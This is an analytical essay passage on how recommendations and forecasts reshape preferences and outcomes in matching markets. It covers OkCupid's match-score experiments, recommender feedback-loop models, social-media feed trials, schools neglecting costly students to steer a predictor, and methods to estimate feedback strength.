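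The last row of the table suggests that we could tell the two models apart by having the same people choose again without the recommendation. School choice rarely allows this because the applicants are new each year. If the site shut down, 40 of the next 100 students would choose West under either model, since they would never have seen a recommendation. Dating services and job sites are easier to study because their users come back.

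Persuasion may change either a student's beliefs about a school's quality or her tastes. If it changed her beliefs, she should return to her earlier preference once she learns the forecast was wrong. But if the recommendation led her to care about something new, such as West's theatre productions, correcting the forecast will make no difference.

### Exposure, experience and the belief that someone is interested

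People may grow to like an option as they see it repeatedly and it becomes familiar. Being matched may also change what they want, either because they learn what they like or because they get used to what they have. They may also warm to someone they think is interested in them.

There is little evidence on what people experience, but the dating site OkCupid has some from an app it once ran that arranged blind dates. Rudder (2014), in *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, reports that people enjoyed these dates about equally regardless of their partner's looks. Yet when women who had gone on the dates judged people online, looks mattered to them as much as to everyone else. Rudder, who co-founded the site, did not test whether a good date changed what people looked for afterwards, and people willing to go on a blind date may be unusual. Still, the comparison suggests that a model trained on whom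 people pick from profiles may learn little about whom they would enjoy meeting.

To launch the app, OkCupid hid every photo on the site for seven hours on 15 January 2013. During that time, people replied to first messages 44 per cent more often, according to Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014). When the photos came back, 2,200 people were in conversations that had started without photos, and Rudder writes that these "melted away". This was a rough version of the second choice described above. The result suggests that hiding the photos had changed what people did but not what they wanted.

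OkCupid also tested what happens when a site tells people that they suit each other. Users answer questions, say how they would like a partner to answer, and rate each question's importance. The site calculates how well each person's answers would satisfy the other, and the match percentage is the geometric mean of the two results (Malysz 2016, *OKCupid*). If one person would be 90 per cent satisfied and the other 40 per cent, the match is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60 per cent. A high percentage therefore implies that the other person would probably like you, but not that they have shown any interest.

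OkCupid first told pairs with a true match of 30 per cent that their match was 90 per cent. It then told well-matched pairs that they were badly matched. Wade (2014) reports in *Does Homogamy Matter* that, in the full version of the test, pairs with a true match of 30, 60 or 90 per cent saw one of these three figures at random, so the displayed figure was wrong two-thirds of the time. OkCupid counted an exchange of four messages as a conversation, and told users their correct percentage after the test.

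The table shows the percentage of first messages that led to a conversation. The figures come from Malysz, Refinery29 and Quartz's *OkCupid experimented on users and proved everyone just looks at the pictures*.

| True match | Told 30% | Told 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 17 |
| 90% | 16 | 20 |

For the badly matched pairs, the false figure also raised the chance of a first message from 14.2 to 16.9 per cent. Their overall chance of having a conversation, found by multiplying the chances at the two stages, roughly doubled from 1.4 to 2.9 per cent. Rudder concludes that "the mere myth of compatibility works just as well as the truth". He gives no sample sizes, so the difference between 16 and 17 per cent may be due to chance.

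The results also show how feedback can make a predictor look more accurate than it is. Normally every pair sees its true match percentage, and conversations follow 10 per cent of first messages between bad matches and 20 per cent between good ones. That gap of 10 points shrinks to 6 when both kinds of pair see a score of 30 per cent, and to 3 when both see 90 per cent. About half of the score's apparent predictive power therefore comes from showing it to people. Rudder says the score correlates with message success and conversation length, but such correlations include this effect.

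Rudder also claims that, as far as OkCupid can measure, the suggestion made people like each other. A four-message exchange is weak evidence of that. One reader commented that people may have given each other a chance because they trusted the site, and suggested asking them a few weeks later what they thought of each other. It would also help to know whether the conversations continued once people learned their true percentage, but Rudder does not report this.

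A belief that interest is mutual can come true even if nobody's basic tastes change. Suppose two people each rate the other at 40 out of 100, would add 30 points if they thought the other was interested, and write only to people they rate above 50. If the site tells them the interest is mutual, both ratings rise to 70 and both people write, so the site was right. If it tells them the opposite, neither writes, and the site again appears to have been right.

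### Recommendations that reshape tastes

Before the recent field experiments, most work on how recommenders might change tastes was theoretical. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in each item as a number that changes whenever the system shows the item. In their simulations, a click raises the number by a small step and ignoring the item lowers it by the same step. At an interest of 0, the user clicks half the time, so the changes cancel out on average. At 1, she clicks 73 per cent of the time, so her interest tends to rise further, while at −1 it tends to fall further.

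They prove that if an item keeps appearing, interest in it will at some point move arbitrarily far from where it began, provided interest always has some chance of rising further when high and falling further when low. If each change in interest also has a maximum size, and the average push away from the middle stays above some minimum at the extremes, interest heads to one extreme and never returns.

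The system can only change how fast this happens, and an accurate predictor makes it faster. In the simulations, a system given the user's exact interests narrowed them faster than systems that had to infer them from clicks, because it kept showing her what she already liked. Random recommendations narrowed them most slowly. Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items and limiting how often each one appears. That may suit a video platform, but a city cannot keep opening new schools. The model also describes someone who sees the same options many times, so it fits a daily user of a dating app better than a student who applies once.

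Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's taste as an arrow. Each item is also an arrow, and how much she likes it depends on the angle between the two. Her rating is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation,

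new taste = old taste + step size × rating × item

and the result is then rescaled to its original length. Items she likes pull her taste towards them, and items she dislikes push it away.

Suppose the system recommends one item repeatedly, with a step size of 0.5. Each recommendation divides the tangent of the angle by 1.5. A user who starts at an angle of 60 degrees rates the item 0.5 at first, 0.65 after one recommendation, 0.79 after two and 0.97 after five. A user who starts at −0.5 reaches −0.97 after five. Users' tastes therefore move toward the item the system chose or toward its opposite, depending on where they started.

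In this model, the system can easily get high ratings by finding something the user mildly likes and recommending it until she loves it. Her eventual ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether the item suited her to begin with.

Dean and Morgenstern instead look for recommendations that leave tastes roughly where they started. Two items at equal angles on either side of a user's taste, recommended equally often, pull her in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel. They show how to find such a mix when the set of items is varied enough. The system has to infer her original taste from her reactions to recommendations that are already changing it, and they give conditions under which this is possible. A site could balance what it shows people in this way, but not their experience of the matches, since a student attends only one school at a time.

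### How sorting affects the preferences of the next generation

Wu and Zhang (2021), in *Preference evolution in different matching markets*, study a feedback loop in a matching market, with marriage as their main example. Some men prefer a wife who works outside the home, and others prefer one who does not. Each woman decides whether to work before she marries, and she is happier with a husband who approves of her choice. Sons prefer wives who make the same choice their mothers made, so women's choices determine men's preferences in the next generation. The model has no predictor, but preferences affect choices and choices affect later preferences, as they do in a market with a predictor.

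In one of their illustrations, marriage is worth 3 to a working woman with an approving husband, 2 to a non-working woman with an approving husband, and 0 to a woman whose husband disapproves. Women's dislike of working follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A negative value means that a woman would rather work, apart from any effect on her marriage.

If couples pair up at random and a share p of men favour working wives, a woman expects a marriage worth 3p if she works and 2(1 − p) if she does not. She works if her cost of working is below the difference, 5p − 2. The more men approve, the more women work, and the more of their sons will approve.

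With assortative matching, as many working women as possible marry men who approve of working wives. Working women compete with each other for these men, so a woman gains more from working when few others do. The table uses these values to track the percentage of men who favour working wives.

| Matching | Start | 1 generation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25 | 23 | 19 | 15 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
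| Random | 35 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 93 | Over 99 | Over 99 |
| Assortative | 25 | 42 | 57 | 69 | 76 | 80 | 84 |
| Assortative | 35 | 52 | 65 | 74 | 79 | 82 | 84 |

Random matching produces two stable equilibria, meaning levels that preferences return to after a small disturbance, with a tipping point between them at about 29 per cent. Under assortative matching, both starting points lead to a single equilibrium. Wu and Zhang also mix the two kinds of matching and prove that one stable equilibrium exists below a critical degree of randomness and two exist above it. The second equilibrium also requires that women care enough about having an approving husband, and that not too many women would work, or refuse to, whatever men preferred.

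When there are several equilibria, the starting data can have a permanent effect. In the linear recursion with weak feedback, the effect of the first forecast fades with each round of retraining. Under random matching here, a 10-point difference at the start grows to more than 95 points and remains that large. If a site's first dataset was unrepresentative and its advice pushed preferences across the tipping point, collecting better data later would not reverse the change. By then people would actually have the preferences that the first model wrongly attributed to them, and would report them in an honest survey. Switching the site off would not reverse the change either.

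A temporary shock can do the same. Wu and Zhang suggest that the Second World War, which drew many American women into work, may have permanently changed attitudes. Their explanation would require fairly random matching. Using American survey data, they estimate how strongly couples sort by whether the husband's mother worked and whether the wife works. On a scale from 0 for random matching to 1 for complete sorting, the average is 0.168, compared with roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for college education. This low level of sorting is consistent with their explanation but does not prove that two equilibria exist.

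A dating site that pairs people with similar answers presumably increases sorting. In this model, that could remove the second equilibrium and make the starting data matter less, which is surprising given the common worry that such sites lock people into their existing tastes. The result depends on competition for partners and on people seeing each other's types correctly, so it might not hold if a site sorted people by its own mistaken forecasts. A follow-up paper, *Marital Preferences and Stable Matching in Cultural Evolution* (Hiller, Wu and Zhang, 2023), examines how the marriage market helps determine whether a society's cultural traits converge or stay diverse.

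### What recent field experiments found

All these models assume that exposure or matching changes tastes. Three large experiments published in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on exposure, though they concern social media rather than matching markets.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment on a video app in India. Kalra replaced the personalised feeds of about 2 million users with randomly chosen posts and left the feeds of 6 million others alone. Over a month, those with random feeds saw 27 per cent fewer posts attacking minorities, mainly Muslims, and shared 20 per cent fewer. But they became 18 per cent more likely to share such a post when they saw one, which suggests that they still wanted this material and sought it out. A survey afterwards found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and was precise enough to rule out a change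 of 5 percentage points.

This is good evidence that a month without personalisation does little to undo existing tastes. Personalisation may still have helped form those tastes, since these people had already been using the app. Kalra's model of the results assumes fixed preferences, so it cannot be used to test whether preferences change.

Introducing an algorithmic feed may affect people's views differently from removing one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. The experiment had 4,965 participants (Scimex, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*). Gauthier and colleagues report that users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely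 to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching the other way had little effect on users' views (Nature Asia).

This apparent change in what people think may have lasted because their chronological feeds still contained material that the algorithm had introduced. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activist accounts, and that users continued to follow them after it was off. In the experiment, the algorithm also had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

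The third experiment shows how a recommender's own learning can look like a change in its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a 2022 campaign on a Chinese short-video platform. For a week, the platform ranked videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep higher than it otherwise would have. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m., to a random tenth of users, and stopped for each user once one of the videos had appeared. In the treated group, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent. The effect lasted for weeks after the campaign.

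Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender. On their account, some users already liked celebrity videos, but the recommender had shown them too few to detect this. Their response to the sleep reminders revealed the preference, and the system then showed them more celebrity content.

The data could also fit a real change in taste, because the treated users had different feeds from everyone else even after the campaign. A cleaner test would give both groups the same feed for some weeks and then compare their choices. Of the three studies, Kalra's comes closest to measuring what people want after their exposure has changed, and it found little change. None followed people through a match, so the effect of living with a partner or attending a school remains largely untested.

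### Learning or steering?

Even a real change in what people want is not necessarily bad. Education changes tastes, and many people are grateful for it afterwards. The concern is that a system may change people's wants for its operator's benefit or simply to make them easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a predictor to reduce its error. It can fit people better as they are, which they call learning, or it can change the data so that they are easier to fit, which they call steering. The error of a new model is then

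error in use = error on current data + change in error due to the model's own effect

In the earlier exam example, the optimal model's forecasts were more extreme than the stable model's. On the results produced under the stable model, their error would be higher, at 0.194 against 0.188. Once in use, they push the pass rates of well-prepared and less-prepared students further apart and the error falls to 0.183, so the whole improvement comes from steering the results.

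Recommenders can have a similar incentive, because a system trained to maximise ratings or viewing time over many months does better if its users come to like what it has to offer. Dean and Morgenstern cite Carroll and colleagues (2021), among others, as arguing that designers of such systems should explicitly aim not to manipulate users. Keeping preferences stationary, which is Dean and Morgenstern's own goal, is one way to do this.

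The case against that goal is that people's original tastes may reflect how little they have seen. The driver in Guangzhou whose family knew only the universities near home would gain nothing from a system that preserved the preference for those universities. Any list of options also has to put something first, so a site cannot entirely avoid influencing its users. On this view, a good adviser helps people discover what they would want if they knew more, and a resulting change in their lists is a success.

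But it is hard to tell from people's later satisfaction whether this has happened. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a user comes to love almost any item that she mildly liked at first, so nearly every recommender would score well in a satisfaction survey. Heavy use doesn't prove approval either. The people who stayed up watching celebrity videos evidently wanted to watch them, but some may also have wanted to go to sleep.

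Better evidence would come from comparing similar people to whom a site had randomly promoted different options. Suppose it promotes engineering to one group of students and medicine to another, and both groups then get thorough information about each field and a chance to try it. If the promotion helped them learn, the two groups should end up with much the same mix of preferences, because what suits them does not depend on what the site promoted. If each group still prefers the field it saw promoted, the site has steered them.

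That would not make the influence harmful, since many people could be happy in either field. Researchers would also need to ask students beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept. Later, they would need to tell students how the site had chosen its recommendation and see whether they stood by their choice. They could also check results that do not depend on the students' current tastes, such as whether they finish the course. There would be much more reason to call a change learning if people had agreed to it in advance and still supported it once they knew its cause than if it merely made their next choice easier to predict.

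## Can schools steer the predictor through the results they produce?

A site's operator can steer applicants by choosing what to show them. Schools can steer them less visibly, because the predictor learns from results the schools help produce. Students leave after one round, but a school returns the next year, when the forecasts for new applicants will depend partly on how well it taught this year's students.

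This should encourage a school to support the kinds of students it wants more of. But it may prefer not to have some students, such as those who need expensive extra help. If it gives the ones it already has a little less help, their results fall. The predictor then forecasts poor results at that school for similar students, and fewer of them rank it first. Ionescu and colleagues described this incentive in their 2021 simulation study, and in 2023 they proved that it exists in a simple market.

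In an adversarial interaction attack, a returning participant accepts a worse result now in order to change later forecasts. A school is called honest if it always produces the result that suits it best in the current round. A system is interaction-proof if no returning participant can gain by departing from honesty. The term echoes "strategy-proof", which concerns what participants report before the match, but it applies to what they do afterward. A market where students choose by distance and subjects alone is interaction-proof. So is one whose predictor learns only from results that predate its announcement, because nothing a school does now can change a later forecast.

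Attacks on ordinary recommender systems usually rely on fake users and fake ratings. A school cannot invent students, since public records show who attended, so it has to change what happens to real ones. The training data then contains only true records, so a check for false ones would find nothing. The school also wants to rank lower with certain students, whereas people who attack a shopping site's recommender generally want their product to rank higher.

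Employers could have the same incentive. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that if assessing candidates is costly, or if the law prevents an employer from turning certain applicants away, the employer might let these candidates' trial periods go badly so that a job recommender stops sending similar people.

### Two schools and two students

The 2023 proof uses two schools, A and B, with one place each. One "cheap" and one "expensive" student arrive each round. A school chooses each student's result, from 0 to 1. A cheap student's result costs the school nothing, so a full result is worth 1 to it. An expensive student's result costs three-quarters of its value, so a full result is worth 1/4. An honest school helps both kinds of student fully because it gains from each.

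A lottery decides which student picks a school first, and the other gets the remaining place. An expensive student chooses the school where the last expensive student did better, or picks at random if there was no difference. Cheap students get full results at both schools, so they always pick at random.

If both schools are honest, each gets either student half the time and can expect (1 + 1/4) / 2 = 5/8 per round.

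Now suppose A has an expensive student and gives no help at all. It loses the 1/4 it would have gained from this student. From the next round on, expensive students prefer B, so A gets one only if the cheap student picks first and chooses B. The chance of that is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If A goes on neglecting the expensive students it does get, it can expect

3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4

per round. That is 1/8 more than honesty brings, in return for a single loss of 1/4.

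Whether this is worthwhile depends on the school's discount factor, β, which is the value it puts on a benefit one round from now relative to the same benefit today. The later gains add up to 1/8 × β / (1 − β), so neglect pays if

1/8 × β / (1 − β) > 1/4

which simplifies to β > 2/3. At exactly 2/3, a school would be indifferent between 2 units of benefit this year and 3 next year. Most lasting institutions are more patient than that, though a head teacher who expects to leave soon may not be.

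Nearly all of A's gain comes from B. B now gets the expensive student three times out of four and can expect 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 7/16, down from 10/16. The schools' combined total falls by 1/16. The expensive students who end up at A get nothing and go there only because B is already full.

Total neglect is the hardest kind to make profitable. If A withholds a share l of the help, the condition becomes

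β > 2/3 × 2l / (1 + l)

so a 10 per cent cut pays for any school with a discount factor above about 0.12. In this model students respond to any difference between the forecasts, however small, so a 10 per cent cut drives away as many expensive students as total neglect does. It also leaves A with about 0.81 per round instead of 0.75.

### How the cuts escalate

B will not stay honest for long, because it can send the expensive students back to A by cutting its own help slightly more than A does. Ionescu and colleagues prove that if β is above 4/5, a school's best response is always to cut one step further than its rival, until neither has anything left to cut. The table shows this process for steps of 25 per cent.

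| Help withheld by A | Help withheld by B | A expects | B expects | Average result of expensive students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither school can gain by changing its behavior alone. Each school now gets 1/2 per round, down from 5/8 at the start. The loop has settled, and the predictor correctly forecasts a result of 0 for expensive students at either school, even though those students could have had a full result at either one.

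Schools need more patience to sustain the equilibrium of total neglect than to make the first cut in help. A school that went back to helping fully would gain 1/4 at once, but would then get the expensive student three-quarters of the time and expect 7/16 per round instead of 1/2. The lasting loss of 1/16 per round outweighs the immediate gain only if the discount factor β is above 4/5. Schools with β between 2/3 and 4/5 would therefore be tempted to start cutting, but total neglect by both would not last.

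### When honesty survives

Honesty is an equilibrium if every student is expensive. When there are enough students for both schools, school A cannot get a better student by neglecting the one it has. When only one student arrives each round, a school that neglects her loses all later students to its rival, which leaves it worse off because even an expensive student is worth having.

This changes if students are a net burden. Suppose a single student arrives each round, and taking her leaves a school worse off by 1 if it helps her and by 1.25 if it does not. A school that neglects her loses an extra 0.25 once. Every later student then goes to the other school, so the first school avoids an expected loss of 0.5 per round and is better off neglecting her if β is above 1/3. With two equally burdensome students and two places, neither school can avoid taking one, and honesty is again an equilibrium.

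The order in which students pick also matters. If the cheap student always picks first, they choose B half the time regardless of what A has done before, leaving A with the expensive student, so neglect only hurts A.

Schools also have no reason to cheat if the forecasts are random or everyone ignores them. In the proofs, trust (t) is the probability that a student adopts the recommended ranking outright. Accuracy (a) is the probability that the recommendation agrees with the latest results, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If A has treated its last expensive student worse than B did, its chance of getting the next one is

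1/2 − t × (2a − 1) / 4

If families don't trust the forecasts, or the forecasts are random, the chance stays at 1/2. With perfect trust and accuracy it is 1/4, as before. Anything that makes the predictor more accurate or more trusted therefore increases the reward for neglect. Ionescu and colleagues point out that the incentive would exist even if guidance counsellors made the forecasts, but that an algorithm that was more accurate and more trusted by families would strengthen it.

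The formula also shows that modest influence can make total neglect unprofitable while leaving smaller cuts worthwhile. Suppose half the students follow the recommendation and it is right 90 per cent of the time. A's chance of getting the expensive student is then 0.4. Total neglect brings 0.6 per round, less than the 0.625 from honesty, so it isn't worthwhile however patient A is. A 10 per cent cut brings 0.69. In this model, total neglect can be worthwhile only if t × (2a − 1) exceeds 1/2, while a small enough cut can be worthwhile at any level of influence above zero.

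### The simulation

The 2021 simulation is closer to a real school district. Each school had 20 students a year competing for its places, and each student arrived with a level of knowledge from 0 to 5. Every school could bring any student up to 5. The predictor used nearest-neighbour prediction, which forecast a student's result at a school from the result of the past student there with the most similar starting level, or from the average result of several such students. Students combined the forecast with the school's prestige, which was the average result of the previous year's students.

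One school then began holding back help from the students who needed the most, while the others stayed honest. Ionescu and colleagues followed the market for 100 years under several matching procedures:

- Under deferred acceptance with a lottery in place of the schools' own rankings, and as many students as places, the school's total benefit rose by a little over 50 per cent.
- With four students for every place, the Boston mechanism gave the largest gain. The school more than doubled its benefit.
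- When students chose in order of their starting level, so that the strongest always went first, holding back help did not pay.
- With four places for every student, it paid only if schools saw students as a burden. The school then neglected everyone and mostly stayed empty.

Noise in the forecasts and students' distrust of them removed the incentive here too. When random error could move a forecast by up to 30 per cent of the scale and students gave it only half the weight, the school made no significant gain under any procedure.

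The large gains depend heavily on an assumption about costs. By default, each point of improvement cost the school 0.95 and brought it a benefit of 1, so helping students was barely worthwhile. A student who rose from 0 to 5 was worth 0.25 to the school, while one who rose from 3 to 5 was worth 3.1. The default cut was also small, at 0.2 points per neglected student, and left the school only 0.01 worse off each time. Because these losses were so small, the school was significantly better off from the third year.

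At a cost of 0.5 per point, neglect looks much less attractive. A 25 per cent cut took until the fifth year to produce a significant gain, and total neglect took until the 45th. Few head teachers would start a policy that takes 45 years to produce a significant gain, so only fairly mild neglect is a realistic temptation in this setting.

When two schools took turns responding to each other, they increased their neglect from 25 per cent to 100 per cent, as in the two-school proof. The average result of all students then fell by 43.2 per cent. The entire loss was among students who had started at level 0, and the others still got full help.

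The 43.2 per cent fall depends on the distribution of starting levels that the researchers chose, so it should not be taken as an estimate for real schools. Under honest schools everyone reaches 5, and under total neglect the targeted students stay at 0. The average therefore falls by exactly the share of students who start at 0. With fewer such students the average would fall by less, although each neglected student would lose just as much. The concentration of the loss among these students is more informative than the size of the average fall.

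### Which assumptions matter most

In the two-school proof, a tiny difference in forecasts redirects every expensive student. This is unrealistic, but the incentive to cut remains without it. Suppose expensive students' own preferences are spread evenly from a 20-point lead for A to a 20-point lead for B, on a 100-point scale, and that they weight their own view and the forecast equally. A 4-point cut by A then changes the first choice of only one in ten of them, but A's expected benefit still rises from 0.625 to about 0.66 per round, for an initial sacrifice of 0.01. A 20-point cut drives all of them away and raises the expected benefit to 0.80. When preferences vary, A therefore has to cut more to get the same effect.

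Personalised forecasts, however, are essential to the result. Suppose the site published one average result for each school. If A neglected its expensive students, its average would fall and cheap students would avoid it too. Both students would then prefer B, and A would get whichever of them lost the lottery. A would still have an expensive student half the time, so it would have given up part of the benefit and gained nothing. Neglect works only if the predictor can learn that A is bad for one kind of student and still good for another. SmartChoice, which made forecasts for individual children, was designed to detect such differences.

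The school must also be able to recognise which students the predictor will treat as similar. This is easy when there are only two labelled types of student, but when the predictor weighs dozens of characteristics, a school that withholds help from one student to deter similar ones might deter a different kind instead.

Delays in the data weaken the incentive. The proof assumes that this round's result changes the next forecast. If results took two years longer to reach the predictor, A would have to neglect expensive students for those two years while still receiving half of them. By the same arithmetic, the threshold for total neglect would rise from 0.67 to about 0.84. The Swiss refugee tool, which learns from three years of employment records, has roughly this kind of delay.

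Ionescu and colleagues do not study detection, which they call a decisive factor. They also exclude strategies in which each school threatens to retaliate if the other starts cutting, because schools would not discuss such discrimination openly and outsiders could hardly prove it. This may be too pessimistic. The tactic works only if poor results appear in the data, so anyone with access could notice that a school's expensive students had started to do worse. A rival can retaliate without proof, and the fear of ending up at 1/2 per round might deter two patient schools from cutting. Small cuts would be much harder to spot, since a few weak results could be bad luck.

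Real families also have sources of information besides the forecast. In the simulation, the only other source was the school's average result, which came from the same students as the forecast. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) reports that parents in San Francisco rely on noisy signals of quality, and that some feel families disproportionately regard a few schools as the best. A school whose reputation rests on such impressions could not easily change it by teaching a few students badly. Such outside information lowers the effective trust in the forecast, which reduces the reward for neglect.

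San Francisco's schools also face a risk that the proof leaves out. They range in size from 100 students to nearly 700, and may close if too few families choose them. In the two-school model, school A always fills its place. A real school that drove families away might be left with empty places, and if its funding depended on enrolment, the school could be better off keeping even an expensive student.

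### Other ways to become less attractive

A school can put students off without a predictor. Bailey (2026), in *Strategic Tanking in Stable Matching Markets*, studies participants who deliberately make a poor impression on particular partners. Suppose schools A and B have one place each. Dina prefers A and Emil prefers B, but A prefers Emil and B prefers Dina. Under student-proposing deferred acceptance, both students get their first choice. But if A makes a bad enough impression on Dina that she comes to prefer B, both students apply to B, which keeps Dina and rejects Emil. Emil then goes to A. Both schools now have the student they wanted, but Dina and Emil are each at the school they originally liked less.

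A could not have achieved this by misreporting its ranking of the two students, because it received only one application. Bailey proves that whenever a market has more than one stable matching, some participant on the side that receives applications can gain by tanking, but no applicant can. If only the receiving side tanks and every move is profitable, the process always stops, but the final matching may be unstable under the original preferences.

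In Bailey's setting, a school that gains by tanking harms applicants but never another school. In the market of Ionescu and colleagues, A's gain is mostly B's loss, because both schools want the same student. If the procedure used the schools' rankings, the cheap student would always get her choice and the expensive one would take what was left, so A would gain nothing by deterring the expensive student. Because the lottery ignores what schools want, they are tempted to get it another way. This agrees with the simulation, where schools stopped gaining from neglect once the strongest students chose first. The drawback of that arrangement is that the weakest students always choose last.

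Hatfield, Kojima and Narita (2011) prove in *Promoting School Competition Through School Choice* that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can guarantee that a school benefits from becoming more popular. A newly popular school may attract a student who leaves a place open at another school, which is then filled by a student the first school preferred. Such cases become rare in large markets under stable procedures like deferred acceptance, but not under the Boston mechanism. The paper also shows that under any stable procedure, greater popularity never reduces a school's enrolment, so a school that cares only about enrolment has no reason to deter students.

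The large-market result is reassuring only where the rankings in the procedure reflect what the schools want. Many districts rank by lotteries and legal priorities instead, and the simulated school gained most under those conditions.

### What real schools do

There appears to be no field evidence that any school has taught students worse to change a predictor's advice. No later study seems to have extended the 2021 paper's model or tested it on real records, though *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024) lists the paper among its references. Bailey does not cite the 2021 paper, and describes whether programmes deliberately perform badly as a separate empirical question.

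The closest parallel comes from England and involves no algorithm. Pupils with special educational needs and disabilities (SEND) are concentrated in certain schools. Primary schools in the top quarter have up to six times as many pupils with a formal support plan as those in the bottom quarter, according to nasen, an association for people who work with such pupils. *High-SEND schools*, a report from the National Foundation for Educational Research, attributes this partly to reputation. Families and local authorities seek out schools known to be inclusive, while some other schools are less willing to develop such a reputation or actively discourage these pupils. Their reasons include capacity and concern about performance measures.

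Schools have some grounds for that concern. Tes' *Revealed* reports an analysis of 73 English schools with far more high-need pupils than expected. Most had a negative score on Progress 8, an official measure of pupils' progress at secondary school. Their intake could account for much of the difference, so these schools do not necessarily teach badly, but a school that becomes known as inclusive may still risk a lower score.

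In a survey of more than 2,000 school leaders for the Sutton Trust's *Selective Inclusion* (2026), 41 per cent of senior leaders said that some schools in their area actively discouraged applications from pupils with SEND. The figure was 50 per cent at schools with the most such pupils and 33 per cent at those with the fewest. These leaders were describing other schools, and several may have had the same one in mind, so the survey cannot show how common the practice is. It does suggest that the theory is realistic in assuming that schools want to avoid costly pupils.

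The English schools mostly seem to discourage families from applying, which is closer to Bailey's tanking than to neglect in the classroom. This is also easier, since a school that can discourage a parent at an open evening doesn't need to spend years producing bad results. Schools would have more reason to neglect pupils if families relied on personalised forecasts instead of open evenings.

Other evidence suggests that competition for students improves schools. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025), a survey of research on school choice, describes gains in how much schools add to their students' learning. The gains were largest at schools that had been performing poorly. Competition evidently does not lead schools to neglect their students in general. But these gains are school averages, and a school could raise its average while doing less for the few students who cost it most.

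## How can a market measure and weaken the feedback?

The more people act on a forecast, the more likely they are to crowd into the same programmes, and the more a school can gain by influencing the predictor. A district that wants to limit the damage needs to know how strong the feedback is, but ordinary records rarely show this. If a programme's cutoff fell after a high forecast, the forecast may have deterred applicants, or the programme may have become less popular for other reasons.

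### Withholding forecasts at random

The most direct test is to withhold the forecast from randomly chosen applicants, or to show different applicants different forecasts, and compare what they do. This works well for measuring changes in lists, as the Chilean experiments did. It can be badly misleading about admissions, because a place given to one applicant is no longer available to another.

Suppose 200 students are interested in a school with 100 places. Without a forecast, 100 apply and all get in. With an encouraging forecast, all 200 apply and a lottery picks 100. The average student's chance of a place is 50 per cent either way, so the forecast doesn't help the students as a group.

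Now suppose the site shows the forecast to a random half of the 200 students. All 100 informed students apply, as do 50 of the uninformed, and the lottery admits two-thirds of applicants. About 67 informed students get in, against 33 uninformed. The experiment seems to show that the forecast raises the chance of admission by 33 percentage points, but the forecast only moved places from uninformed students to informed ones.

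Statisticians call this problem interference. It also means that comparing the two groups cannot show how far the cutoff moved, since both face the same one.

Information can also spread from the group that receives it to the comparison group. Campos (2026, *Social Interactions, Information, and Preferences for Schools*) gave parents in Los Angeles information about school quality and also studied their neighbours. Both groups came to prefer schools that add more to their students' learning. Treating the neighbours as an unaffected comparison group would therefore have underestimated the effect.

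Researchers can avoid most of this by randomising whole districts, or whole markets where students apply across district borders, but their estimates will be less precise. If a trial covers 20 districts with 1,000 applicants each, and 2 per cent of the variation in results is between districts, the 20,000 applicants provide about as much information as 950 independent ones would.

Withholding a forecast shows the effect of having one, but to estimate the feedback strength b, researchers have to vary the forecast's value. If a site raised its cutoff forecasts by 4 points in randomly chosen districts, and the real cutoffs there came out 2 points lower than elsewhere, b would be −0.5. But publishing figures the site knew to be wrong would deceive applicants, as OkCupid deceived its users, with more at stake. The site could instead choose at random between two forecasts it could honestly defend,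 such as last year's cutoff and a two-year average.

### Estimating the feedback from past forecasts

Hardt shows that an analyst can sometimes work out b from retraining alone. The method needs three forecasts in a row, each fitted to the results that the previous one produced. For example, a site might forecast 50 applications to a programme, then 60, then 55.

1. The forecast first rose by 10 and then fell by 5. In the simple recursion, each change is b times the one before, so b = −5 / 10 = −0.5.
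2. The second forecast equals s + b × the first. The stable component is therefore s = 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 85.
3. The resting point is s / (1 − b) = 85 / 1.5, or about 56.7.

The site could publish 56.7 straight away and skip the remaining rounds. This helps more when the feedback is strong. For example, forecasts of 50, 60 and 45 imply b = −1.5 and a resting point of 54, which ordinary retraining would never reach. The method also works with penalised retraining, after a small correction for the penalty.

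Estimating b from the ratio of two successive changes fails if the market is also changing for other reasons. Suppose b is −0.5 and s is 85, as before, but a rival programme closes after the second forecast and s rises to 100. The third forecast is then 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 70. The forecasts of 50, 60 and 70 rise by 10 each time, so the method gives b = 1, which would mean there is no resting point. In fact, the forecasts are converging on about 67. Hardt's analysis confirms that the ratio no longer isolates b once s or b can vary over time.

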